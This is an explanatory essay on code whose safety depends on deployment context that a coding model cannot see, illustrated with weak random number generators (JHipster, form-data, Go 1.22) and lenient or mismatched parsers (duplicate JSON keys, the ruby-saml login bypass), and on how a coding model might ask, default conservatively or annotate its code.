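# How AI models should handle code whose safety depends on a use they cannot see

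## The same code can be safe in one program and unsafe in another

A coding model is an AI language model that writes computer programs from requests in ordinary language. One such request might read "write a function that returns a random ID". A few lines of Python satisfy it:

```python
import random, string

CHARACTERS = string.ascii_letters + string.digits

def random_id():
    return "".join(random.choice(CHARACTERS) for _ in range(20))
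```

The function joins twenty letters and digits picked at random. This works well if the user is drawing a chart and needs a distinct label for each line. Each character has 62 possible values, so there are about 7 × 10³⁵ possible IDs, and two lines will practically never get the same one. But the user might instead run a website and put the ID in the link that the site emails to people who have forgotten their passwords. Anyone who has that link can set a new password and take over the account. OWASP's *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit body for web security, requires that the token in such a link come from a cryptographically secure generator, be long enough to resist guessing, belong to a single user, and stop working after one use or a suitable time. Twenty characters are long enough, and other code would handle expiry, but the function's generator is not cryptographically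 secure.

Python's `random` module is a statistical generator. It is fast and its output is evenly distributed, but an observer who sees enough of that output can work out the generator's internal state and predict the numbers that follow. With a cryptographic generator, nobody can in practice predict the output, even after seeing what came before. According to the manual page for Python's `secrets` module, which provides a cryptographic generator, `random` is for modelling and simulation and `secrets` is for passwords and tokens. Replacing `random.choice` with `secrets.choice` fixes the reset link, and the chart works as well as before.

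GitHub's *Use of insufficient randomness as the key of a cryptographic algorithm* gives a good rule of thumb for telling the two uses apart: a value is security sensitive if predicting it would let an attacker do something otherwise impossible. A password reset token meets this test because an attacker who guesses it can take over the account, but a chart label does not. GitHub adds that a simple generator may be preferable for values that aren't security sensitive, because it is more convenient and probably faster. Similarly, *CWE-338*, the entry on weak generators in the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration, counts such a generator as a weakness only when a product uses it "in a security context".

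Apache Commons' `RandomStringUtils`, a Java helper that returns random strings, was safe in Liquibase but unsafe in web applications generated by JHipster. The helper, which until 2024 drew its strings from a statistical generator, worked the same way in both. Liquibase, a tool that updates the structure of databases, uses it for internal identifiers, as a user explains in Apache Commons' *LANG-1748*, and an attacker would gain little by guessing those. JHipster, which generates the skeleton of a web application, produced applications that used the helper to create passwords, account-activation keys and password-reset keys. An attacker who obtained a reset link for his own account could compute the links for everyone else's, according to OSV's *CVE-2019-16303* (2019), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities. GitHub's *Detect JHipster Generator Vulnerability CVE-2019-16303* lists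 the severity as 9.8 out of 10.

### What a coding model has to go on

The chart and the reset link differ in their deployment context, which is where and how the code will run, including who can reach it, what data it holds, and what other code does with its output. The request for a random ID mentions none of this, so it is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information on which the right answer depends. Reviewers need this information as much as the code's writer does. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) points out that whether a function makes a program vulnerable often depends on where the program calls it. Without that knowledge, nobody can decide whether the function is safe there.

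How much a model can see depends on the product it runs in. Some code-completion assistants receive only the file the programmer is editing. A chat assistant receives the user's request, anything the user pastes in, and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator (the company that built the product). A coding agent is a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, so it can find out much more. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that its agent can consult the project's files, the command line, the recent history of changes, notes from earlier sessions, and a file of instructions written by the project's developers. Such a file can include security rules, and the Open Source Security Foundation has published a guide to writing them (OpenSSF, 2025). But when a long session fills the model's working memory, Claude Code summarizes the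 conversation, and early instructions may be lost.

An agent with access to the whole project could check whether the random ID is safe by searching for the places that call the function. Finding one that builds a reset link would settle the question. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a set of security tasks for coding models, sorts its tasks by where the model can find the security property the code needs: in the request and the file to be changed, in related code elsewhere in the project, or in neither. The unseen context is the part of the deployment context that is missing from everything the model has been shown, so it shrinks as the model reads more, but it seldom disappears. *Poster: Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to "implement a file upload service", which doesn't specify whether the service faces the public, runs inside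 a company, or admits only trusted users. The answer may depend on a firewall setting that no file in the project records.

Some of the context does not exist yet when the model writes the code. A function in a shared library will go into programs that nobody has started, and people copy code that works. *PEP 506* (D'Aprano, 2015), the proposal that gave Python its `secrets` module, reports that the first search result for generating passwords in Python was a tutorial that used the ordinary `random` functions. The tutorial was not meant for web applications, but D'Aprano thought it likely that similar techniques ended up in them.

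A harmless ID can also become harmful because of other code in the same program. D'Aprano quotes a developer's account of Plone, a system for managing websites, which printed a random number on each error page so that visitors could cite it when they complained. An attacker would have gained nothing by guessing that number. But Plone's login cookies and reset links used the same kind of generator, so anyone who triggered enough errors could collect enough numbers to predict the cookies and links too. The fault lay with the cookies and links, but a model working only on the error page could not have known that printing the number gave anything away.

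In *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions*, Balter and Wheeler (2025) attribute part of the risk in AI-written code to assistants that "don't truly understand context". Models have improved a great deal since then, and a better model will get more from a file name or a stray comment. But better understanding can't supply a fact that is missing from the material, and an expert human programmer given the same one-line request would have the same problem.

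### Misuse, and code that is unsafe almost everywhere

Two other problems resemble this one but call for different treatment. The first is misuse, where a user hides a harmful purpose, for example by asking for a "network testing tool" in order to break into other people's machines. The model doesn't know the user's intention, and the user has a reason to lie about it, so asking accomplishes little and the model mainly has to decide whether to help at all. The person who wants a random ID has no such reason to lie, because a guessable ID would harm them and their customers. The model can therefore get an honest answer by asking how the ID will be used, if the user knows.

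The second kind of code is unsafe in almost every use. The standard example is a database query that a program builds by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. A visitor who types a fragment of the query language instead of a name can read or erase the database. The model can avoid this without knowing anything about the deployment, because the safe form takes almost no extra work and is better even in a hobby program. It passes the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, whereas the pasted version tends to break on names with an apostrophe, such as O'Brien.

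Some requests fall between this case and the random ID because their security needs are unstated but easy to infer. Ma and colleagues give the example "implement a login API", which doesn't mention protecting passwords, although every login needs that. It is a specification failure if the model omits the protection because nobody asked for it and the model didn't infer the need, whereas it is a capability failure if the model couldn't have built the protection even when asked. The model can't infer the security needs of the random ID from the request, because the wording fits both uses equally well.

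Makers of static analysers met the same difficulty before coding models existed. A static analyser examines code for dangerous patterns without running it, typically by tracing how data from outside reaches sensitive operations, and has little besides the code to go by. Sonar's *Managing Security Hotspots* divides the findings of the company's analyser, SonarQube, into two kinds. A "vulnerability" needs fixing at once, whereas a "hotspot" is sensitive code that a developer must judge in context. Sonar's example of a hotspot is a cookie without the flag that confines it to encrypted connections. The omission may be a mistake, or the cookie may be a tracking cookie that its designers meant to send over unencrypted connections too. Sonar is gradually turning hotspots into vulnerabilities to simplify the classification, so the developer of the tracking cookie will get an alarm instead of a request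 for review.

Tests can't settle whether the code is safe either. A functional test checks that code does its job, and both versions of the ID function pass because they return twenty characters from the permitted set, with no repeats in a million calls. A security test checks that a known attack fails. Here it would try to predict the next ID from a run of earlier ones, and the version with `random` would fail. But whoever writes that test has already assumed that somebody wants to predict the ID. If the test were run on the chart program, it would report a flaw that no one could exploit.

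### Three replies to the request

A model that cannot tell which program it is writing for may ask the user before it writes or finishes the code: "Will this ID protect anything, such as a login or a reset link, or is it only a label?" This question applies GitHub's rule of thumb, and a user who knows the answer can give it in a word. Asking takes the user's time, and the delay is longer when an agent is halfway through a long task and the user is away. In some settings there is no one to ask. For example, Anthropic describes a non-interactive mode of Claude Code, meant for scripts and automated checks, that carries out a single prompt and exits.

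Or the model may say nothing and write `secrets.choice`. This is a conservative default. The model doesn't know how the code will be used, so it chooses the version that stays safe in the more dangerous uses. This makes the code slower or less compatible. D'Aprano records that when Python's developers discussed making a cryptographic generator the standard one, opponents feared that it would be slower. They also pointed out that scientific simulations and game replays need to restart the generator from a known state to get the same numbers again, which a cryptographic generator does not allow.

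For a random ID, these drawbacks are usually minor. Evil Martians' *Nano ID*, a JavaScript library for generating such IDs, uses the secure generator by default and is advertised as 50% faster than the built-in alternative. It also includes a predictable version for environments without a hardware source of randomness.

Even a security change that should slow a program only slightly can cause unexpected delays. On 13 July 2024, Apache Commons released version 3.15.0 of the library that contains `RandomStringUtils`, and the helper now used Java's "strong" secure generator. The Liquibase user then found that deployments were timing out. Liquibase needed many identifiers, and on that user's Linux system the strong generator waited for the operating system to gather fresh randomness, which arrived at three or four bytes a second. By version 3.17.0, six weeks after the first change, Apache Commons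 had made the strong generator optional and switched the default to Java's ordinary secure generator, which is still cryptographic. Other kinds of code have no such milder option. A lenient parser, which accepts input even where it breaks the format's rules, can be made strict only by rejecting files that some users need it to read.

The third reply keeps the simple generator and adds an annotation, a comment in the code or a warning beside it that states in which uses the code is unsafe:

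```python
# Predictable. Fine for labels; never use for passwords,
# session IDs or password-reset links.
def random_id():
    ...
```

A warning does not affect the chart program or require the user to answer questions, but it helps only if someone reads it. Before Apache Commons changed the helper's generator, the manual page, *Class RandomStringUtils*, already included a warning that the generator was not cryptographically secure. D'Aprano explains that a similar warning in Python's manual was not enough because developers may never open the page, may not realise that their use involves security, or may have copied the code from a website that left the warning out.

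In *To aid with CVE-2019-16303, consider upgrading RandomStringUtils default RNG*, Eigler asked Apache to change the generator itself, though he conceded that the documentation had never promised safety. He noted that the fix for JHipster's flaw was being repeated "THOUSANDS of times" across the affected projects. The current version of the helper has methods named `secure()` and `insecure()`, which puts the annotation in the call, so anyone who copies the line also copies the warning.

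A model can combine these replies, for instance by using the cryptographic generator and noting briefly that a faster one would be enough for labels. Developers can influence which reply a model tends to give through written instructions or fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples.

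## Random numbers: a flaw in the form-data library and a change in Go

Statistical and cryptographic generators both compute a long sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed.

An early statistical generator from the Unix operating system is small enough to show by hand how an observer can predict the next number. Cox and Valsorda (2024), in *Secure Randomness in Go 1.22*, an article for the blog of the programming language Go, print its source code. The generator stores a single number *x* between 0 and 65,535 and replaces it at every call:

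*x* ← (13077 · *x* + 6925) mod 65536

Here "mod 65536" means the remainder after division by 65,536. The function then returns *x* without its highest binary digit. With a seed of 1, the first three results are 20,002, then 18,903, then 32,432. Anyone who knows the formula and sees 20,002 can put it in place of *x* and get 18,903, even though the two numbers look unrelated. Dropping the highest digit doesn't prevent this, because that digit never affects the ones below it.

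The formula also has a statistical defect. Its results alternate between even and odd, so a program that used even for heads and odd for tails would always alternate between the two. The manual page warned that the routine's author "has never been known to write one that worked". Java's ordinary generator, `java.util.Random`, still uses the same kind of formula.

Later statistical generators reveal less at each step. The one in the first version of Go stores 607 numbers and returns one of them at each call, so an observer needs 607 results to know the whole state and can then compute every earlier and later number. PCG, which Melissa O'Neill published in 2014, scrambles its state before returning anything and passes many statistical tests that other generators fail, but at least one version of it is reversible.

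A cryptographic generator starts with randomness that the operating system collects from physical events, such as the timing of key presses and network traffic or electrical noise in the processor. An encryption or hashing algorithm can turn about 256 bits of this randomness, called a seed, into a sequence of any length. To predict the next number, an observer would have to break the algorithm or try an impossibly large number of seeds.

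### A request ID and a separator

In July 2025 a flaw became public in form-data, a JavaScript library that programs use to send forms and files to other servers. Ecosyste.ms' *form-data uses unsafe random function in form-data for choosing boundary* lists about 424 million downloads of the library in one month and 1.7 million code repositories that depend on it.

Such a form is sent as one block of text, with a separator between fields. The sending program picks the separator, which must not occur inside any field, or the receiver would split that field in two. The form-data library picked it with `Math.random()`, JavaScript's statistical random number generator. That is good enough to avoid a match by chance, because ordinary text will almost never contain the same long random number.

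It is no longer good enough if a field contains text from someone who knows the separator in advance. That person can put the separator in the text, and the receiver will then read part of the text as extra fields that the sending program never meant users to control.

An attacker has to see other numbers from the same generator to predict the separator, and many web applications display some. Servers often attach a random ID to each request so that engineers can match an error a visitor sees with the server's records. OSV's advisory on the flaw, *GHSA-fjxv-7rqg-78g4* (2025), gives these request IDs as a common example of how the numbers leak. But it also calls `Math.random()` "a fine place to get these sorts of IDs" and notes that OpenTelemetry, a toolkit for tracing requests, uses it to generate them.

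The advisory is right about the IDs by GitHub's rule of thumb, since nobody gains anything by predicting one. But showing an ID to people is harmful, because the ID and the separator come from the same sequence of random numbers.

An application is vulnerable only under two conditions:

1. It reveals values of `Math.random()` to outsiders.
2. It uses form-data to pass text from users to another system, where extra fields could do damage.

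The form-data maintainers could not see whether either condition would hold in a given application. A developer adding request IDs to a server had no reason to wonder how a library separates form fields.

Plone's error numbers caused trouble in the same way, but the values at risk were login cookies and reset links, which any programmer would recognise as secrets. A separator doesn't look like a secret, because the receiver has to know it and it needs to be hidden only from the people whose text is in the form, and only until the program sends the form.

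A coding model asked only to build the form or only to add the IDs would see half of the problem. An agent with access to the whole project could find both halves if it also read the installed libraries. It still might not learn how the receiving system handles an extra field, since that system may belong to another company. According to OSV's advisory, some receivers replace the earlier value when a field is repeated, while others keep both values in a list.

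Severity ratings for the flaw vary widely on CVSS, a standard scoring system that runs from 0 to 10. OSV's *CVE-2025-7783* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, gives it 9.4, or "critical". GitLab's *CVE-2025-7783* (2025) gives it 8.7, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-7783* gives it 5.4. The 9.4 isn't strictly comparable with the other two scores, because it uses version 4 of CVSS and they use version 3.1.

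GitLab and Red Hat, however, used the same version of the scoring system and gave the same answer to every question but two. Both judged that an attack works over the network, is hard to carry out, and needs neither an account nor any action by a victim. They disagreed about how much an attacker could read and how much an attacker could change. GitLab rated both "high", and Red Hat rated both "low". Red Hat's explanation is that the flaw affects only specific applications that include the library.

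Six months earlier, an almost identical flaw in undici, another JavaScript library for sending web requests, had received a score of 6.8, according to OSV's *GHSA-c76h-2ccp-4975* (2025). The raters of that flaw assumed that an attack would require user action and would not reach beyond the vulnerable program. Linux distributors also disagreed about the severity of the form-data flaw. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-7783* lists it as medium priority for Ubuntu and important for SUSE.

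A score for a library has to cover every application that includes it, and the applications that include form-data range from unaffected to badly exposed. The raters lacked the same facts as the library's developers, but the developers could have avoided the problem without them. A program needs only one separator per form, so a cryptographic generator would not have slowed it noticeably.

### How CodeQL decides whether a weak generator matters

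CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, checks for weak random numbers and has to determine from the code alone whether a number needs to be unpredictable. GitHub's *Insecure randomness* describes the JavaScript version, which traces each value from a weak generator through the program and raises an alarm if the value reaches somewhere that requires secrecy. GitHub's *Module InsecureRandomness* for JavaScript lists two such destinations, cryptographic keys and "sensitive writes", places where a program stores data that might be sensitive. GitHub's *Module InsecureRandomness* for Go lists cryptographic algorithms and functions that appear to deal with passwords.

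CodeQL can recognise a cryptographic key fairly easily, because the program passes it to a known encryption function. For other sensitive data, it relies largely on the names of variables and functions. GitHub's *Module SensitiveActions* describes a library that "tries to guess" where a program stores or produces such data, and many of the library's categories depend on those names. GitHub's *Module HeuristicNames*, from the Python version, contains text patterns for names that suggest passwords, secrets, certificates or account details. In GitHub's example of bad code, a function called `insecurePassword` builds a password by adding a random number to a fixed word.

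This method would probably miss the flaw in form-data, because "boundary", the usual term for the separator in a form, doesn't suggest a secret. It would probably also miss `random_id`, unless the calling program stores the result under a more revealing name. A language model can use the same clues, as well as comments and documentation, but it too depends on somebody having written down the purpose.

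An analyser can instead flag every weak generator and let the developer decide. Semgrep, a competing analyser, has such a rule for Java. The rule can't miss a dangerous use of the generators it covers, but developers may ignore its warnings. In *Should random() be banned?*, O’Malley reports that developers at the company behind Semgrep fixed none of the seven cases flagged by a rule of this kind.

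### Weak generators in ChatGPT's code

In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) counted how often ChatGPT used a weak random number generator where a strong one was needed. Of 82,843 real conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 in which ChatGPT had written code, 3,032 included code that used random numbers. They ran a pattern-matching analyser over the code and reviewed its detections by hand, which left 17 weak uses, 15 in Java and 2 in Python. The paper puts the rate at 0.47% of code snippets, though 17 out of 3,032 conversations is 0.56%.

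Other weaknesses were much more common. About a fifth of the conversations involving hash functions, which condense data into a short fingerprint, contained code that broke at least one of the analyser's rules.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues call their rates lower bounds. They reviewed only the code that the analyser had flagged, and its rules for random numbers were limited to one each for C#, Java and JavaScript, three for Python and none for PHP. Reviewers could also recognise a dangerous use only if the conversation revealed it. If somebody asked for a random ID and pasted the function into a password-reset page the next day, the conversation would look harmless. The 17 cases therefore include only visible mistakes, and nobody knows how many of the other conversations produced code that was later used for security. The models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, several generations behind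 today's.

Users rarely supplied the missing information themselves. Across 1,214 English conversations containing code that the analyser had flagged, the study classified only six follow-up messages as secure coding.

In a separate experiment, the researchers sorted weaknesses into three levels of severity and put weak random numbers in the lowest, along with configuration problems. That ranking may be fair for an average program, but JHipster's predictable reset links scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

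### Go puts a cryptographic generator behind its ordinary functions

The designers of a programming language can reduce the danger for everyone who uses it. Go has two packages for random numbers, `math/rand` for statistical uses and `crypto/rand` for secrets. Both had a `Read` function that produced random bytes, and because programs refer to a package by the last part of its name, a call to either function was written `rand.Read`. Only the import line at the top of the file showed which one a program was using.

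In Go 1.20 the team deprecated the `Read` function in `math/rand`. It still worked, but programmers' tools began to flag each use. Cox and Valsorda then heard from developers who had learned from these warnings that they had been making cryptographic keys with the package's statistical random number generator. Anyone who discovers this needs to investigate in detail where the keys went and whether an attacker could have seen enough of the generator's other output to work out the keys.

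Go 1.22, released in 2024, switched the ordinary functions of `math/rand` to a cryptographic generator called ChaCha8Rand. It is based on ChaCha, a cipher by Daniel J. Bernstein that is common in encrypted web connections. ChaCha turns a secret key into a long stream of random-looking data, and a program encrypts a message by combining it with the stream. ChaCha8Rand returns the stream itself as random numbers.

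The web usually uses a form of ChaCha with 20 rounds of mixing. Go uses eight, which is about 2.5 times as fast, and Cox and Valsorda cite the cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson's argument that eight are secure. The operating system supplies the first key. After every 16 blocks of output, the generator withholds the last 32 bytes and uses them as its next key. An intruder who copied the program's memory could therefore recover only the numbers generated since the latest key change.

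ChaCha8Rand is never more than twice as slow as the old generator, and on typical servers the difference is at most 3 nanoseconds per number, or 3 milliseconds per million numbers. The old functions shared one generator, so parts of a program running in parallel had to wait for each other. According to the proposal for Go's *math/rand/v2*, a revised version of the package, the team removed this waiting, and the time saved offset part of the slowdown from cryptography.

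One commenter on the proposal objected that the generator needs 304 bytes of memory per thread, 19 times as much as PCG, and wanted PCG as the default. Another replied that 304 bytes is negligible next to the memory the operating system already reserves for each thread.

Go also avoids the delays that hit Liquibase, because ChaCha8Rand takes only a seed from the operating system and computes the rest itself.

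The change also protects values that few programmers would think of as secrets. Cox and Valsorda give the example of a UUID, an ID that should be unique across all computers. Go's old generator took a seed of only 63 bits, so a program that made a UUID on starting up could produce at most 2⁶³ different ones, and duplicates became likely after about 2³¹ (two billion) UUIDs. ChaCha8Rand takes a 256-bit seed, which removes the problem. Their other example is a server that assigns incoming requests to several machines at random. An outsider who could predict the assignments might overload one machine.

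The team also switched the generator that picks seeds for Go's maps, the language's built-in lookup tables. Cox and Valsorda say they don't know whether maps need cryptographic seeds, but the change "seemed prudent and was trivial to switch". Their reasoning supports a conservative default when the use is unknown, and it is persuasive here because the cautious choice took so little work.

Go 1.22 made one exception, for programs that called `rand.Seed` to set their own seed. In those programs, the functions in `math/rand` went back to the old generator so that the programs would still get the numbers they expected. A call to `rand.Seed` affects the whole program, including code by other people. On the discussion page for Go's *math/rand*, Cox had already complained about programmers who set a seed in their own package "just in case".

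As a result, the same line of Go can return a predictable or an unpredictable number, depending on the Go version and whether another package calls `rand.Seed`. A coding agent can look up the version the project requires and search for the call, but a model that sees only the current file cannot.

Cox and Valsorda still recommend `crypto/rand` for secrets, because the operating system's generator has better-protected state, keeps receiving fresh randomness, and has had more scrutiny. The documentation of Go's *math/rand/v2* still warns that the output might be easy to predict, and GitHub's rule for Go still treats `math/rand` as insecure. A model that has learned from these warnings will rightly choose `crypto/rand` for a password, but the consequences of picking the wrong package are now much smaller.

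### Reasons to keep statistical generators

Like Python's developers, some Go developers wanted repeatable numbers. Before version 1.20, Go gave every program that didn't set a seed the same sequence of random numbers. When Cox and Rob Pike, one of Go's creators, proposed a random seed instead, several developers objected because games, simulations and scientific models can depend on a repeatable sequence. Cox tried the change on all of Google's Go tests, and about 2 in 10,000 failed, all of which compared a program's output with a stored copy. He argued that programs that need a fixed sequence should set a seed.

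A cryptographic generator can also produce repeatable runs. ChaCha8Rand returns the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, and the Go team published a specification so that other software can reproduce it. Only generators that take all their numbers from the operating system make repeatable runs impossible. ChaCha8Rand's numbers are unpredictable as long as the seed is secret, and anyone running a simulation can publish the seed.

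Another objection in the Go debate came from a developer whose junior colleagues often asked why `math/rand` gave them the same numbers on every run, and learned about the two kinds of generator that way. With a random seed, the developer argued, the numbers would look fine and the mistake would go unnoticed. Cox answered that accidental misuse was no reason for "making math/rand as bad as possible". The developer's concern was valid for Go 1.20, whose numbers changed from run to run but were still predictable. Go 1.22 largely resolved it by making the numbers hard to predict too.

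Speed is a stronger argument in programs that need large quantities of random numbers. Machine learning programs use them to shuffle training data, set a model's initial weights and switch off parts of the network during training. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) describes the overhead of cryptographic methods in this setting as "practically untenable". Go's figure of 3 nanoseconds is compatible with this because it applies to ordinary programs on ordinary processors, whereas machine learning often runs on specialised hardware and needs numbers from particular distributions.

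Even in machine learning, Prabhu and colleagues make an exception for differential privacy, which adds random noise to a computation so that the result doesn't reveal any one person's data. The protection fails if an attacker can work out the noise, so the generator must be cryptographic. The researchers found existing software that didn't use one. Training programs also add noise to images to give a model more varied examples, and a statistical generator is good enough for that. A request to "add Gaussian noise to this array" could be for either kind of program.

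### Whether other languages have followed

Cox and Valsorda hope that all languages will eventually use cryptographic generators for ordinary random numbers. Swift, Apple's programming language, had adopted this aim before Go did. According to its documentation, as copied in Fuchsia's *Random APIs*, the default generator on every platform should be cryptographically secure "to the extent possible". Fuchsia's copy from September 2020 has the same wording. Rust's standard library has an experimental default source that takes its data from the operating system and is suitable for making keys. Its documentation warns that this source can be slow on some systems and suggests another generator for programs that need many random numbers but no security.

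Java has not made a similar change, and GitHub's *Insecure randomness* for Java still warns that `java.util.Random` is not cryptographically secure. Python's `random` module also still uses a statistical generator. *Random Number Generator Recommendations for Applications*, a guide for programmers, says that most popular languages either specify few requirements for their built-in generators or supply weak generators.

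In JavaScript, even carefully written code can end up using the weak generator. Cox and Valsorda cite `keypair`, a package that creates encryption keys. It uses the secure generator where the environment provides one and otherwise falls back to `Math.random()`.

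## Lenient parsers: the robustness principle and the ruby-saml login flaw

Users are more likely to notice a stricter parser than a stronger random number generator, because the parser rejects files that a lenient one would have read.

A parser turns text into data that a program can use. A text editor, for example, might keep its settings in JSON, a common format that pairs names with values:

```json
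{
  "theme": "dark",
  "font_size": 12,
  "font_size": 14
}
```

Someone edits this file by hand and adds a new font size without deleting the old one. A strict parser reports an error, and the editor may not start. A lenient parser picks one of the two values, and at worst the text is the wrong size. Most users would prefer the lenient parser here.

The file does not clearly break the rules of JSON. RFC 8259, the internet standard for the format, recommends that names be unique but doesn't require it, and warns that programs handle repeated names unpredictably. Many keep the last value, and some report an error. A second standard, ECMA-404, places no restriction on names. Fótyék (2025) reported this difference as a contradiction in *RFC Errata*, and the reviewer rejected the report the next day. The database MySQL kept the first value until Hatlen (2017) asked for a change in *Bug #86866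 Use last-wins strategy for duplicate keys in JSON objects*. The same file could therefore give a font size of 12 in one program and 14 in another.

This disagreement is dangerous if the repeated name controls permissions. Suppose one program checks a request for a new account and another creates the account. If they keep different values, the check approves one set of permissions and the account receives another. CouchDB, another database, had a flaw of this kind in 2017 because its two JSON parsers, one written in Erlang and one in JavaScript, treated repeated names differently. According to the blog post *encoding/json/v2 Waited Five and a Half Years to Become Go’s Default*, an ordinary user could use the flaw to become an administrator.

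Go's original JSON library accepts objects with repeated names. *A new experimental Go API for JSON* (Tsai, Martí and colleagues, 2025) argues that a library should "err on the side of safety" and reject them by default, as the new version does.

### The robustness principle and its critics

Internet engineers have long had a rule that favours lenient parsers. The robustness principle is to "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept", which means a program should follow the specification exactly in its own messages and tolerate mistakes in messages from others. Jon Postel included an early version in the 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol because different people might interpret the specification differently.

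In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) criticise the principle but accept much of the case for it. The document is RFC 9413, part of the numbered series in which internet engineers publish standards and advice. They agree that a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, benefits more from early use than from a perfect specification. Early specifications always have gaps, and tolerance let people use protocols before finding them all. They also agree that software should survive bugs and resist hostile messages. They object to programs that silently accept input the specification doesn't provide for, or that guess what the sender meant.

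They argue mainly that tolerance spreads errors. If a program sends slightly faulty messages and every receiver quietly accepts them, the program's developers never hear about the fault, so they don't fix it. Anyone who writes a new receiver then has to handle the fault too, or the receiver will fail on messages that all the others accept. Eventually the fault becomes part of the protocol in practice, although no specification mentions it. Strictness can also sustain itself. If most receivers reject faulty messages, developers of a new program discover their mistakes immediately and have to fix them.

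Thomson and Schinazi give an example from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. A client's opening message can list optional extensions in any order, but some widely used servers dropped the connection if the last one was empty. Client developers worked around this by always putting a non-empty extension last. The servers were too strict with valid input, a mistake coding models also tend to make when they write parsers. By tolerating the fault, client developers made it permanent, because every new client then needed the same workaround.

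Tolerance can also weaken security by hiding bugs that someone would otherwise find. Thomson and Schinazi consider the danger greatest where security depends on both sides interpreting a message the same way, as it did in CouchDB.

They limit their argument to protocols on the internet, and to cases where developers can update the software in use. Some devices rarely or never receive updates, and other programs may have to tolerate their faults for a while. Strictness also needs support from the specification and from enough existing programs. Otherwise, strictness can split a protocol's users into groups whose software no longer works together.

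Some formats should be flexible by design. Thomson and Schinazi mention HTML, the language of web pages, where flexibility helps non-experts write pages. They also cite BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic. Its specification required a router to reset its connection to a neighbour after an invalid update. But routers don't always check the information they pass on from other routers, so the neighbour might not have caused the fault. Many operators used routers that broke this rule and discarded only the affected route. In 2015 a new specification adopted this more tolerant practice and gave exact rules for each kind of error, which every developer could look up.

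The Internet Architecture Board, the committee that published RFC 9413, recorded "broad but not unanimous approval". Some engineers doubted that the advice applied in all situations.

Most of this argument doesn't apply to a parser for the text editor's settings, because only the user writes the file and no other program has to interpret it the same way. The argument would apply fully if the same function read requests from other companies' servers. A model asked only to "write a function that reads this JSON" may be unable to tell where the JSON will come from.

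### Two parsers in one login check

SAML is a standard that lets employees log in once to a central service and then use many applications. The login service sends each application a digitally signed document that names the user. The document passes through the user's browser, where the user could alter it, so the application must check the signature before it accepts the name.

Applications written in Ruby can leave this check to a library called ruby-saml. RubyGems' *ruby-saml 1.18.1* (2025) lists about 120 million downloads of the library. In March 2025, GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* disclosed a flaw in it. An attacker with a single valid signature from an organisation's login service could log in as any user in that organisation. Anyone with an ordinary account could get such a signature, because the service signs every user's login document. GitHub, which was considering using the library,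 also found that the flaw affected its competitor GitLab.

The signature covers the user's name only indirectly. The login service computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the statement that names the user, puts the hash in a separate block, and signs that block. To connect the signature to the name, the application has to confirm both that the signature matches the block and that the hash in the block matches the statement.

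The library made both comparisons. But it used two parsers, Nokogiri and REXML, to read the document, which is in a text format called XML. Each parser supplied one side of each comparison:

| Comparison | Read by Nokogiri | Read by REXML |
|---|---|---|
| Does the signature fit the block? | The block | The signature |
| Does the statement fit the hash? | The statement naming the user | The hash |

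The library should have taken the hash from the block whose signature it had checked. But an attacker could write a document in which the two parsers found different blocks. The genuine signature matched the block that Nokogiri found, while the false statement matched the hash that REXML found in an unsigned block. Both checks passed, so the application accepted a name that the login service had never sent.

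GitLab's *CVE-2025-25291* (2025) rates the severity at 9.8 out of 10 and lists "Interpretation Conflict" as one of the underlying weaknesses.

Lenient parsing was part of the problem. When Nokogiri finds certain errors in a document, it keeps parsing and adds them to a list that the calling program has to check. According to GitHub, checking the list would have blocked at least one working attack. It would not have stopped the parsers from interpreting other documents differently.

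GitHub identifies a more basic mistake in the code that combined the parsers' results. The library had already extracted the signed block with Nokogiri. It would have been safe even with two parsers if it had taken the hash from that block. GitHub advises that once an application has verified part of a document, it should use information from exactly that part.

Nokogiri seems to have been added to the library alongside REXML because REXML could not convert XML to the standard form that the hash requires. Removing either parser quickly would have broken applications that relied on the library's existing interface. The maintainer learned of the flaw in November 2024 and fixed it in version 1.18.0, released on 12 March 2025. Version 1.18.1, from July 2025, still needs both parsers.

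The maintainer also released version 1.12.4 to repair an older series of the library, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-25292* (2025) lists that version as fixed. In December, however, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) reported that the repair was incomplete and that differences between the parsers could still let an attacker in. Anyone who had chosen 1.12.4 in March had been exposed for nine months. Some users of the library may have waited much longer to learn whether their version was affected. In August 2026, Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) still marked the package in the 2024 edition of Ubuntu as "Needs evaluation".

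The same versions had another flaw in the step that converts XML to its standard form. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66568* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that the conversion could return empty text when the XML was invalid. The library then hashed the empty text as if the conversion had worked. A program that only displayed documents might have shown a blank page, but in ruby-saml the mistake let an attacker bypass the login.

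### A parser's safety can depend on another parser

A user might ask a coding model to write a function that extracts the hash from a login document. The function would pass a functional test on ordinary documents whether it used REXML or Nokogiri. Its safety depends on how the rest of the application reads the same document. The request might not include that information, and a close review of the function alone would not reveal it.

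In ruby-saml, a single function called both parsers. Two people reviewing the code for GitHub noticed this independently, and a coding agent that read the whole function could too. In other cases, the second parser may belong to a separate program, or to another company whose code the agent can't read. The form-data flaw involved the same kind of unseen context, because the danger depended on how a distant system handled repeated fields.

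A model could ask the developer, "Does another program read this document, and does either program use it to decide what someone may do?" A developer who designed the whole system could answer easily, but one who had only installed ruby-saml would probably not have known that it contained two parsers.

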